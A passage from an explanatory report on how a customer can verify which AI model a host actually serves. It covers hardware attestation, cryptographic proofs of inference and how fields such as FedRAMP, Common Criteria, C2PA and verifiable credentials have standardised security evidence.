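If somebody has tampered with the third program, the second has already added the third's digest to the value before the third starts. Nothing that runs later can restore the expected value without breaking the hash function.

The weights usually enter the report indirectly, through the inference program, which hashes them as it loads them and passes the root (77c2…0b in our example) to the chip to include in the report. The bank believes the root because the measurements identify the program that computed it. The chip would also sign a report from a program written to output 77c2…0b regardless of which weights it loaded, so someone has to inspect the program before its measurement goes on the verifier's list.

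### One request, from the bank to a decision

1. The bank sends the host a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The inference program creates a key pair inside the TEE. The processor then signs a report containing the start-up measurements, the nonce, the public key and the model's root. RATS calls this *evidence*.
3. The bank forwards the evidence and its nonce to the verifier. The verifier checks that the chip's key traces back to the maker, that the nonces match, and that the measurements are among its *reference values*.
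4. The verifier signs an *attestation result*, which might state that the hardware is genuine, its firmware is current, and the model's root is 77c2…0b.
5. The bank checks the verifier's signature and compares the root with the ones in the developer's signature and the evaluator's test result.
6. If they match, the bank encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the attested key can read it. The reply comes back through the same encrypted channel.

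Without the nonce, the host could send a report from last month, when it was still running the right model. The key prevents a different attack, in which the host has a machine running the right model answer the bank's challenge and then passes the prompt to a cheaper machine.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older. If an intruder takes over the inference program an hour after start-up, a new report will still contain the old measurements.

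The host could also get the attestation result from the verifier and show it to every customer, as a traveller shows a passport. The banks then don't have to contact the verifier, but they do have to decide how old a result they will accept. A common format matters most for the results in this arrangement, because the banks need to read only those, while each verifier can read the chip makers' private formats.

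### Combining reports from several chips

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a standard container for such claims. A simplified token for the bank's host could look like this:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "7f31…e2",
  "model_root": "77c2…0b",
  "channel_key": "a90c…5d",
  "submods": {
    "processor": {"dbgstat": "disabled", "program": "inference-12"},
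    "gpu-0":     {"dbgstat": "disabled", "firmware": "96.1"}
  }
}
```

The standard defines `eat_nonce`, `submods` (the parts of a device) and `dbgstat`, which shows whether anyone can use the chip's debugging functions. An attacker could use those functions to get around the chip's protections. The other field names are invented. Two hosts could pick different names for the model's root, so they would need to agree on a profile before one program could read both hosts' tokens.

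An EAT is either a CBOR Web Token, which uses COSE signatures, or a JSON Web Token, which uses JWS. Software that checks OpenSSF model signatures requires a DSSE envelope, so the bank needs a second program to check its host's reports.

The processor and the GPU often come from different makers, and each signs its own report. In RATS, such a machine is a *composite device*, in which one part, the *lead attester*, collects evidence from the rest. The program in the processor's TEE would do this by sending the nonce to the GPU, collecting the GPU's report and passing both reports on. The verifier needs reference values from both makers. If the machine has eight GPUs, the verifier should check all eight GPU reports and reject the machine if any of them fails.

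The host could fetch a genuine GPU report from a different machine, so the program in the TEE has to open an encrypted channel to the GPU that holds the reported key, and send the weights and prompts only through that channel. The bank again relies on the measured program to do this.

RFC 9334 describes roles and messages but no data formats. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a proposed wrapper for carrying any of these messages. It would let software recognise a message and pass it to the right checker, but the verifier would still have to understand what each chip maker puts in the message.

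### Running evaluations inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies remote attestation to evaluations. The design suits an evaluator that won't show its questions to the developer and a developer that won't hand over its weights. Each checks the TEE's attestation report, then encrypts its material so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the digests of the model, the test code and the questions to a single result. The statement goes into a transparency log.

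A service can later load the same model into another TEE. Each customer then gets a report that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its test result. If the bank's host offered this, the bank would know that the 970 refusals came from the same model that answers its prompts.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

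| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

On the same number of cores, running in the enclave was 10% slower than running without it. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because the enclave needed a larger rented machine. Doing without a GPU added much more time and cost. At these prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that compares the 4-core machine without an enclave to the GPU. If the evaluator's 1,000 requests produced 500 tokens each, the enclave would take about three days and cost $29, while the GPU would take 41 minutes and cost 60 cents.

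Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. NVIDIA's H100 has this protection, but when they wrote in June 2025, it did not cover several GPUs working together. The bank's 140 GB model doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100.

The host could compress the model to fit. The design allows for this by having a TEE do the compression and sign a statement that the smaller copy came from the original, so a quantised copy can be traced to its source. The statement can't show that testing the copy is a valid approximation of testing the full model, although Schnabl and colleagues say it lets a developer convince others of this. In their tests, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, though the two also ran with different context sizes.

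Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which uses attestation in a working service. Apple publishes the server software for outsiders to inspect, and its devices send AI requests only to servers that attest to running published software. The system's main purpose is to keep those requests private. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so a customer has to trust one company for all three.

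### What the bank has to trust

The bank relies on the chip maker to protect the keys it certifies. Anyone who copies one of those keys can sign evidence for a machine that doesn't exist. The bank also relies on the chip's firmware. When someone finds a flaw in it, the verifier must stop accepting the old version, and honest hosts that haven't updated will fail the check.

Reference values matter just as much, because a host that supplies its own can approve a program that reports a false root. Schnabl and colleagues address this by publishing the software image and its build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild the image and compare the measurement.

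Physical attacks are harder to defend against. In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors, and one team obtained keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. Schnabl and colleagues' claim that memory encryption denies physical attackers access to data in use therefore looks too strong. This risk matters to the bank because the company it wants to check keeps the servers in its own building.

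RFC 9334 suggests a partial answer, accepting particular devices instead of every device from a maker. The bank could insist on listed machines in a data centre that somebody other than the host controls. It could also run the same evaluation on several makers' hardware, so that a forger would have to break each maker's hardware to fake a consistent result. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken TEE would be enough to leak the weights and the questions.

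Song objects that attestation also ties customers to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### What a cryptographic proof shows

A proof can remove the hardware maker from the list of parties the bank has to trust. *Zero-knowledge* proofs, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines them, let one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything beyond the proof itself. In the bank's case the statement would be

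y = F(W, x, r)

where *y* is the reply, *F* is the model's calculation, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random numbers that help choose each word. The host must not pick *r* freely, or it could keep trying until it got a reply it liked.

Checking such a statement can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the host claims that

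$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

or A × B = C. Once the host has fixed C, the bank picks two random numbers, say v = (1, 10). It multiplies B by v to get (65, 87), then A by that result to get (239, 543). Multiplying C by v also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the host had written 51 instead of 50, the second number would have been 553.

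For tables 4,096 numbers wide, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. A wrong C passes only if v happens to cancel the error, which is very unlikely when the bank draws v from a large enough range.

Systems for whole models build on the same idea. They combine the checks on all the layers so that the bank needs only some values that depend on the weights. The host supplies those values and shows that they match a commitment to the weights. The host also derives the "random" choices by hashing everything it has fixed so far, which avoids back-and-forth messages with the bank. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so many machines can prove one reply in parallel.

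The commitment identifies the model. In Sable it is the root of a Merkle tree computed once from the weights. A host that ran a smaller model couldn't produce a valid proof against it. The bank should get the commitment from the developer, not from the host.

This root differs from the 77c2…0b in the developer's file signature because Sable converts and encodes the weights before hashing them. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the conversion and confirm that both roots were computed from the same model. For secret weights, the evaluator could ask for proofs during its test and include the proofs' commitment in its signed result. A customer whose replies came with proofs against that commitment would know that the result applied to the same weights.

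### Proofs need exact arithmetic

Zero-knowledge proofs require exact arithmetic, but rounding in ordinary inference varies from run to run. Most systems therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which can give different answers from the original.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a reply came from Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with an integer version of the model, and none matched that version's first choice of token at every position. Ordinary replies can fail to match even when nobody has switched the model, so a host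 offering strict proofs has to serve the integer version, and the evaluator has to test that version too.

The change reduces quality. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the original model at 86.3% of positions. It scores 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

### How large and how fast

Proofs have become much faster since 2025. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, dealt with models the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The figures below for zkGPT and Sable come from Solberg. Those for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for VerInf and the start-up Attestable come from Infobae's account of Anthropic's report.

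| System | Model | Reported proving time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, hardware and claims differ. Attestable hasn't published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

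FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB, and the bank could check it in 17 seconds without a GPU. But proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are larger, at 135 MiB for such a request, and they aren't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models like our developer's, whose weights are public. But our developer's model has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as any model Solberg tested.

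The bank would also have to check what each proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Researchers saw no slowdown when they checked every token, but Solberg says this option applies a looser test than whether each token is "the model's first choice". He adds that FlashProve doesn't check random word choice, and that it accepts a reply the host has cut short as if the model had written a shorter one. Solberg has a rival system, but a buyer should ask about limits like these.

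Software faults are another risk. Anthropic's team proved properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running program all agree. Ticong reports that FlashProve is listed in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to add it to its commercial services.

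### Proving only a sample

The bank could save money by requesting proofs for only a random sample of replies after receiving them. If the host used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). At Sable's price for 4,096-token requests, the 100 proofs would cost $6.40. The bank would have to keep its own copies of the prompts and replies. It would also have to treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the host could decline to prove the replies that came from the cheaper model.

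Song's design instead samples within each reply. The host runs its normal software and records the calculation, then proves randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for rounding. This avoids the integer version, but at the default settings a host could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. The largest model with a complete proof in Song's summary of results has 4 billion parameters.

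*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method, in which the host commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a small sample for the customer to check. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, took 388 seconds to prove an inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. However, the sampled check reveals some of the weights and could miss a change that affects only a small part of the calculation.

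Proofs could also support claims about training, which otherwise depend largely on the developer's word. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

### Choosing between hardware and proofs

| | Remote attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
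| What the bank trusts | Chip makers, firmware, reference values, the measured program and physical security | The cryptography and the verification software |
| Measured cost | 10% less speed on the same processor cores | 41 to 94 times the time of ordinary inference |
| Largest model in these tests | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 32 billion, or 400 billion with about 17 billion in use per token |
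| What the host can serve | The ordinary model | Usually an integer version |

For everyday requests, attestation is more practical if the host can get suitable GPUs and the bank accepts the risk of physical tampering. Proofs make more sense for a sample of replies, or for a dispute in which neither side trusts the other's hardware. The bank could require attestation for every request and proofs for a few. The host would then have to serve the provable version all the time, because it wouldn't know in advance which replies the bank would pick.

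Neither kind of evidence can show that the evaluator chose a good test. A TEE or a proof could establish that the model refused 970 of these 1,000 requests, even if 900 of them were so crude that any model would refuse. The scoring program could count any answer beginning with "Sorry" as a refusal, and the evidence would correctly record that program's digest. To judge the test, someone who understands cyberattacks has to read the requests and the scoring rule. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the evaluator agrees on the requests and the rule with a regulator and keeps them from the developer, so the bank depends on the regulator's judgement of the test's quality.

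## How other fields standardised security evidence

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply, but not whether the developer's engineers need a second person's approval to copy the weights. For claims of the second kind, the bank depends on what people tell it. Other fields have tried for decades to standardise such evidence. This section compares their attempts by what they standardised, who may issue the evidence, who checks it, and why people adopted it.

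### A form for the chief executive to sign

In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, directing NIST to write guidance on secure software development and the White House budget office (OMB) to make agencies comply with it. In September 2022, OMB instructed agencies to use software only from producers that had attested to certain secure practices. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set out the standard form for this attestation.

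The chief executive signs, or an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attests that, to the best of their knowledge, the company consistently does four things:

- It builds software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login and monitoring.
- It makes a "good-faith effort" to secure its own code and the components it gets from others.
- It keeps provenance records for both "to the greatest extent feasible".
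- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and lets outsiders report them.

The form standardises the wording of the claim and little else. It identifies a product by name and version but includes no digest, so an agency can't use it to detect an altered file. The signature also covers future versions until the company tells its customers that its practices have changed. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete.

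A company could attach a report from an approved outside assessor instead of having its chief executive sign. Otherwise, the main safeguard was the threat of prosecution for a wilfully false statement. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that a statement was wilfully false, because a company can fall well short of good practice and still say that it made a good-faith effort.

The Biden administration came to think that signatures weren't enough. Its January 2025 order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), said that some suppliers committed to secure practices but left well-known vulnerabilities unfixed. The order called for machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. CISA was to check a sample, the government would publish the results by company, and failures could be referred to the Attorney General.

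President Trump deleted those provisions less than five months later, in the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) dismissed them as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance checklists ahead of real security. On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the original requirement for the same reason, adding that the requirement did not address insecure hardware.

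Agencies therefore no longer have to require the form, but they still can, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) suggests that some agencies may stop asking for attestations while others write their own forms, as a few had already done. A supplier with ten agency customers could then have to fill in ten different forms. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers.

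Both administrations recognised that a company's signed promise is weak evidence of what it does. Biden decided to have such promises checked, and Trump stopped requiring them. Neither Biden's order nor OMB's memorandum gives figures on whether suppliers that signed had fewer vulnerabilities than those that didn't.

### Security plans that software can read

The form has four broad headings, but a full security assessment can cover hundreds of controls. FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, has traditionally had providers describe each control in Word documents. Under its older process, called Rev5, a security plan often runs to 800 pages or more.

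NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) represents security control documents as structured data. A *catalogue* lists controls and gives each an identifier. A *profile* selects the controls that apply, a *system security plan* describes how an organisation implements them, and *assessment results* record what an assessor found. Because all four use the same identifiers, software can list every required control that has no satisfactory finding.

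Suppose the auditor tests whether copying the weights requires two people. NIST's catalogue has a control for this, called dual authorization, with the number AC-3(2). An abridged OSCAL record, with shortened identifiers, could look like this:

```
{
  "assessment-results": {
    "metadata": {"title": "Developer audit", "version": "1.0"},
    "import-ap": {"href": "audit-plan.json"},
    "results": [{
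      "start": "2027-03-01T09:00:00Z",
      "observations": [{
        "uuid": "o-1",
        "methods": ["TEST"],
        "collected": "2027-03-02T14:00:00Z",
        "description": "Tried to copy weights-1 with one approval. Refused."
      }],
      "findings": [{
        "title": "Copying weights needs two people",
        "target": {"type": "objective-id", "target-id": "ac-3.2_obj",
                   "status": {"state": "satisfied"}},
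        "related-observations": [{"observation-uuid": "o-1"}]
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The finding records the auditor's conclusion and links to the observation that supports it. The bank's software can read the conclusion, "satisfied", and a person at the bank can see that it rests on a single attempt to copy one file one afternoon. Signing an OSCAL record requires other tools, so the auditor could make the record the predicate of an in-toto statement.

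A standard catalogue can leave the control the bank cares about untested. FedRAMP's June 2026 rules (FedRAMP, 2026) list the controls that Rev5 providers must address for Class D, its most demanding class. The access section includes separation of duties but not dual authorization. A cloud host could therefore hold the highest FedRAMP certification and still let a single engineer copy the developer's weights.

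### A year without a single OSCAL submission

FedRAMP says it began work on OSCAL with NIST in 2016. *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation by the OSCAL Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the language, gives the date as 2018. Version 1.0 came out in 2021, and FedRAMP received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022. But none of the more than 100 Rev5 authorizations that FedRAMP processed in 2025 used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of FedRAMP 20x, a newer process built around automated evidence, used it either.

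Feedback collected by the OSCAL Foundation helps to explain this. Users considered OSCAL technically viable and valued its flexibility, but found it too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They also complained that its flexibility creates ambiguity. If two hosts can record the same control in different places, a reader needs extra software even though both files are valid OSCAL.

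FedRAMP also blamed a "chicken or the egg" problem. Agencies had no reason to buy software for reading machine-readable files because providers weren't sending any, and providers had no reason to send them until agencies would read them. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed refusing new Rev5 packages that were not machine-readable from 30 September. A year later, existing providers that hadn't switched would lose their certification.

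FedRAMP's offer would have let providers replace OSCAL with any public format that five certified providers agreed to maintain, because software can convert one structured format into another. That reasoning is optimistic, since even SPDX and CycloneDX, which are mature formats with overlapping purposes, lose information in conversion.

Most commenters objected that the change was too complex, and nearly all asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) moved the deadlines into 2027 and limited the full requirement to Class D. FedRAMP planned to let other Rev5 providers supply most of their material as simple structured text. It refused to build the missing tools because that would take several years and a budget increase of three to five times or more. It left that work to industry and named the OSCAL Foundation as one partner.

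The final rules, released in June, rely on schemas that FedRAMP wrote itself. Where a rule has a schema, FedRAMP (2026) requires providers to supply a JSON file that conforms to it. The schemas are deliberately small, and providers can add to them. Providers must supply the most important file, described in FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), in both JSON and human-readable form. For each rule, the provider states whether its measures are suitable and whether they work, and the record includes independent checks of both.

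The provider is responsible for the accuracy of its whole application, even if it hired someone else to write it, and must have checked the package within the previous seven days. For every class above the lowest, a recognised assessor must also have completed an assessment within the previous three months. For the lowest class, FedRAMP instead accepts a recent SOC 2 report, the kind at issue in the accusations against Delve, but it also asks for verified documents about the audit engagement.

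Draft rules from May, in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), require agencies' tools to read and write both OSCAL and other JSON files, but a provider can now meet FedRAMP's basic requirement with something simpler than OSCAL. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, which will push newcomers towards 20x. FedRAMP's change log (2026) shows that it announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the second most demanding class, only on 2 November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the new files work.

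A better format also doesn't ensure that the contents mean anything. FedRAMP's January proposal quotes a 1990 review in which NIST couldn't tell whether agencies' security plans were real planning tools or paperwork produced to satisfy a submission requirement. FedRAMP now wants more evidence taken directly from running systems, and the proposal excluded text written by generative AI from such evidence. Each security indicator needs at least two automated checks for 20x Class C and at least four for Class D. Automated checks work well for settings that a program can read, such as whether staff need a second factor to log in. Someone still has to judge whether those settings suit a company that guards valuable model weights.

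### Common Criteria and certificates that cross borders

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is a standard for evaluating the security of individual products. It grew out of separate American, Canadian and European government schemes in the 1990s. Member countries recognise one another's certificates, so the maker of a firewall doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation in each one.

1. Experts and government buyers write a *protection profile*, a set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls.
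2. The vendor writes a *security target*, which states what its own product does and which profile it claims to meet.
3. The vendor pays a laboratory to examine the product. An accreditation body has already checked that laboratory's competence, and the national scheme has approved it.
4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.
5. Other member countries accept the certificate.

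Under Common Criteria, only the certification body can issue a certificate, which gives a buyer more assurance than a laboratory's evaluation alone. In 2008 Cambridge researchers used simple tools, including a paperclip, to tap card data inside two payment terminals common in Britain. The banking industry had described the terminals as "evaluated" under Common Criteria, but Britain's certification body had certified neither.

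Even a genuine certificate covers only what the vendor asked the laboratory to examine. Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 at the fourth of seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product. The protection profile it met assumed a well-managed system with no hostile users, so it didn't cover a company that connected the same software to the internet. The evaluator's result is limited in the same way if its 1,000 requests were all in English and the bank's customers write in French.

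Vendors complain mainly about cost and delay. An evaluation can take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate applies to only one version, so a vendor that fixes a serious flaw the following week must either get the change reviewed or sell an uncertified product. Critics add that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives laboratories a reason to be lenient. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the American scheme lacked good performance measures, which made it hard to show that the evaluations had improved security.

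The scheme has since become narrower. The American authority moved from general assurance levels towards protection profiles that specify the tests, which makes evaluations quicker and easier to compare. Since 2014, members have been required to recognise a certificate only if it is at one of the two lowest levels or based on a profile that several countries developed together. Countries were evidently less willing to rely on one another's laboratories for the most demanding evaluations.

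Vendors put up with all this because governments buy a lot of software. Since 2002, US policy has required national security systems to use evaluated products, and other governments have similar rules. Few vendors seek certificates for products they don't expect to sell to these governments.

Protection profiles would suit AI better than the rest of the scheme would. If regulators agreed on the requests, settings and scoring rule for a cyber test, two evaluators' results would be comparable. But if the developer updates its model every month, a year-long evaluation of one exact version would be out of date before the bank received it.

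### C2PA: signed histories for photos and videos

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, has a format for recording where media come from. A C2PA manifest contains *assertions*, such as "this camera took the picture" or "an AI model generated it", and a *claim* that lists the digest of each assertion. A COSE signature covers the claim. One of the assertions holds a digest of the picture itself, which no longer matches if someone changes the pixels.

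When a newspaper crops a signed photo, its editing program makes a new manifest and lists the original as an *ingredient*. A reader can follow the ingredients back to the camera.

The signature usually identifies the maker of the device or program, not the photographer. C2PA keeps a *trust list* of certificate authorities whose certificates a checking program should accept. In 2025 it opened a conformance programme, in which manufacturers submit evidence that their products follow the specification and protect the signing keys. Products that pass can get certificates from authorities on the list. Google's Pixel 10 phones qualified at the higher of the programme's two security levels.

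Protecting a signing key doesn't help if the device signs the wrong thing. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera could combine an unsigned picture with a new exposure and sign the result as its own photograph. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

More often, the manifest disappears. Social media platforms compress uploaded files, which alters the bytes and often deletes the attached data. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA manifest to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see it. Viewers can't draw any conclusion from a missing manifest, since most genuine photos have never had one.

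C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere, which a program can look up using either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint that survives compression. This recovers the history, but the match is approximate, so a person should compare the recovered original with the picture. A California act of 2025 may also help, because from 2027 it prohibits large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets widely adopted standards.

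A missing signature is less of a problem for the bank than for someone scrolling through photos, because the bank has few suppliers and can refuse unsigned models.

### Atlas: the same format for training pipelines

Atlas, a framework that Intel researchers published in 2025, applies C2PA to machine learning. Datasets, programs and models each get a manifest, which can list others as ingredients. For the four-file model, the manifest would list web-text-3 and base-0 as ingredients, much as an edited photo's manifest lists the original. Atlas runs steps of the pipeline in trusted execution environments and uses a transparency log to protect the records.

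CoSAI rejected C2PA for model signing because C2PA does more than a signature needs. Atlas uses those extra features, since a chain of ingredients is a natural way to describe a model built from other models. Its designers tried a prototype on two example pipelines, which shows that the approach can work but not that developers want it. C2PA's trust list is meant for media products, so a bank would still have to decide for itself whose training records to believe.

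### Showing the result and hiding the findings

*Verifiable Credentials*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is designed for statements that one party issues and another holds and shows to others. A university can issue a degree to a graduate, who later shows it to an employer. The employer checks the university's signature without contacting the university. In the audit case, the auditor issues the credential, the developer holds it and the bank checks it.

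The W3C standard defines common fields, such as the issuer, the subject and the dates of validity, and supports several kinds of signature. SD-JWT, which the IETF published as RFC 9901 in November 2025, adds selective disclosure to the signed tokens commonly used on the web. Anyone can issue credentials in these formats, so the bank again has to decide which issuers to accept.

Suppose the auditor wants the developer to be able to show the bank that it passed, and when, without showing the findings. The auditor first writes three *disclosures*, each with a fresh random salt:

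```
["p4Zk…", "result",   "passed"]
["T9wm…", "date",     "2027-03-12"]
["c7Ue…", "findings", "Two former employees kept access for nine days…"]
```

It hashes each one and signs a token that contains only the digests:

```
{
  "iss": "auditor.example",
  "sub": "developer.example",
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": ["8be0…", "1f6a…", "d35c…"]
}
```

The developer sends the bank this signed token with the first two disclosures. The bank checks the auditor's signature, hashes both disclosures and looks for the resulting digests under `_sd`. If it finds both, it knows that the auditor signed "passed" and "2027-03-12". Each digest is a salted commitment, so the bank learns nothing about the findings from the third. The developer can give a regulator all three disclosures, and the same signature will cover them.

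The auditor should shuffle the digests so that their order doesn't reveal which field is which. It can also add decoy digests to hide the number of fields.

Because the developer chooses what to reveal, it could mislead the bank. If the audit had ended in "failed", the developer could show the bank only the date. If the auditor had recorded "passed" in one field and "three serious deviations" in another, the developer could show only the first. The auditor should therefore put the result, date, scope and number of deviations directly in the token, where the developer can't hide them, and let the developer withhold only the text of the findings. The bank would then know, for example, that the developer passed with one deviation, and could ask to read the finding.

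A credential is easier to withdraw than a log entry, because an old log receipt stays valid after a correction. In a companion W3C standard, the issuer publishes a list of bits and gives each credential a position. The auditor withdraws a report by changing its bit from 0 to 1. The bank downloads the whole list, which has at least 131,072 positions (16 kilobytes before compression), so the auditor can't tell which credential the bank is checking. The bank needs a recent copy to see whether the report has been withdrawn.

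SD-JWT is likely to spread through Europe because it is one of the formats that EU digital identity wallets use. EU law requires member states to offer citizens a wallet by the end of 2026, and many banks will have to accept it about a year later. A European bank may therefore already own software that can check the auditor's signature, but that software won't be able to interpret "deviations" or read the developer's model signature, which uses a DSSE envelope.

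### Did refusal make the formats spread?

| Case | What people standardised | Who may issue | Who checks | What drove adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US attestation form | The wording of a promise | A company officer | Usually nobody, unless an assessor takes the officer's place | A purchasing rule, until January 2026 |
| OSCAL and FedRAMP's schemas | Controls, plans and findings as data | The cloud provider, with an assessor's input | Assessors, FedRAMP and agencies | Very little until FedRAMP set deadlines |
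| Common Criteria | Requirements, evaluation methods and certificates | National certification bodies | Approved laboratories, then the certification body | Government purchasing rules |
| C2PA | Signed media histories | Makers of devices and programs | Viewers' software, if the data survives | Companies' own interest and expected laws |
| Verifiable Credentials and SD-JWT | Portable statements, some with hidden fields | Anyone the reader accepts | The reader's software | For SD-JWT, EU rules on identity wallets |
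| Certificate Transparency | Public logging of web certificates | Certificate authorities | Browsers and monitors | Chrome's refusal of unlogged certificates |

One explanation for these differences is that a format spreads when whoever controls access rejects anything that lacks it. Certificate Transparency fits this best, because certificate authorities couldn't sell certificates that Chrome rejected. OSCAL's slow adoption also supports this explanation, because for years nobody rejected Word documents and almost everyone sent them.

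Yet FedRAMP had the same kind of power in 2026 and retreated. More than 500 cloud services held Rev5 certifications, and FedRAMP said that it could not simply abandon them. Chrome could be stricter because software can log a certificate in a moment, whereas people need months to convert an 800-page security plan. A threat to refuse suppliers is credible only if most of them can comply and the buyer could manage without the rest. The attestation form was easy to complete, but it was required for less than two years because it depended on a policy that the next administration disliked.

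C2PA is a partial counterexample. Camera makers and AI companies adopted it, perhaps to earn trust or prepare for regulation, although no large platform refuses unsigned pictures. But recipients still make little use of the signatures, as the *Washington Post*'s test showed. SPDX at first spread without a gatekeeper, because it saved companies work in tracking licences. The law can also oblige recipients to accept a format, as with Europe's wallets, instead of letting them reject everything else.

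Refusal also spreads only the evidence that the gatekeeper checks. Chrome checks for a signed timestamp from an approved log, which a certificate authority can't forge. Agencies checked for an officer's signature, so that was what they received. If a model hub refused every upload without a valid model signature, it would probably get signed models fairly quickly, since signing takes little effort and software can check the result. If it demanded an audit of every developer, it would face FedRAMP's problem and might settle for a form instead.

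## Draft formats for evaluations, security controls and agent actions

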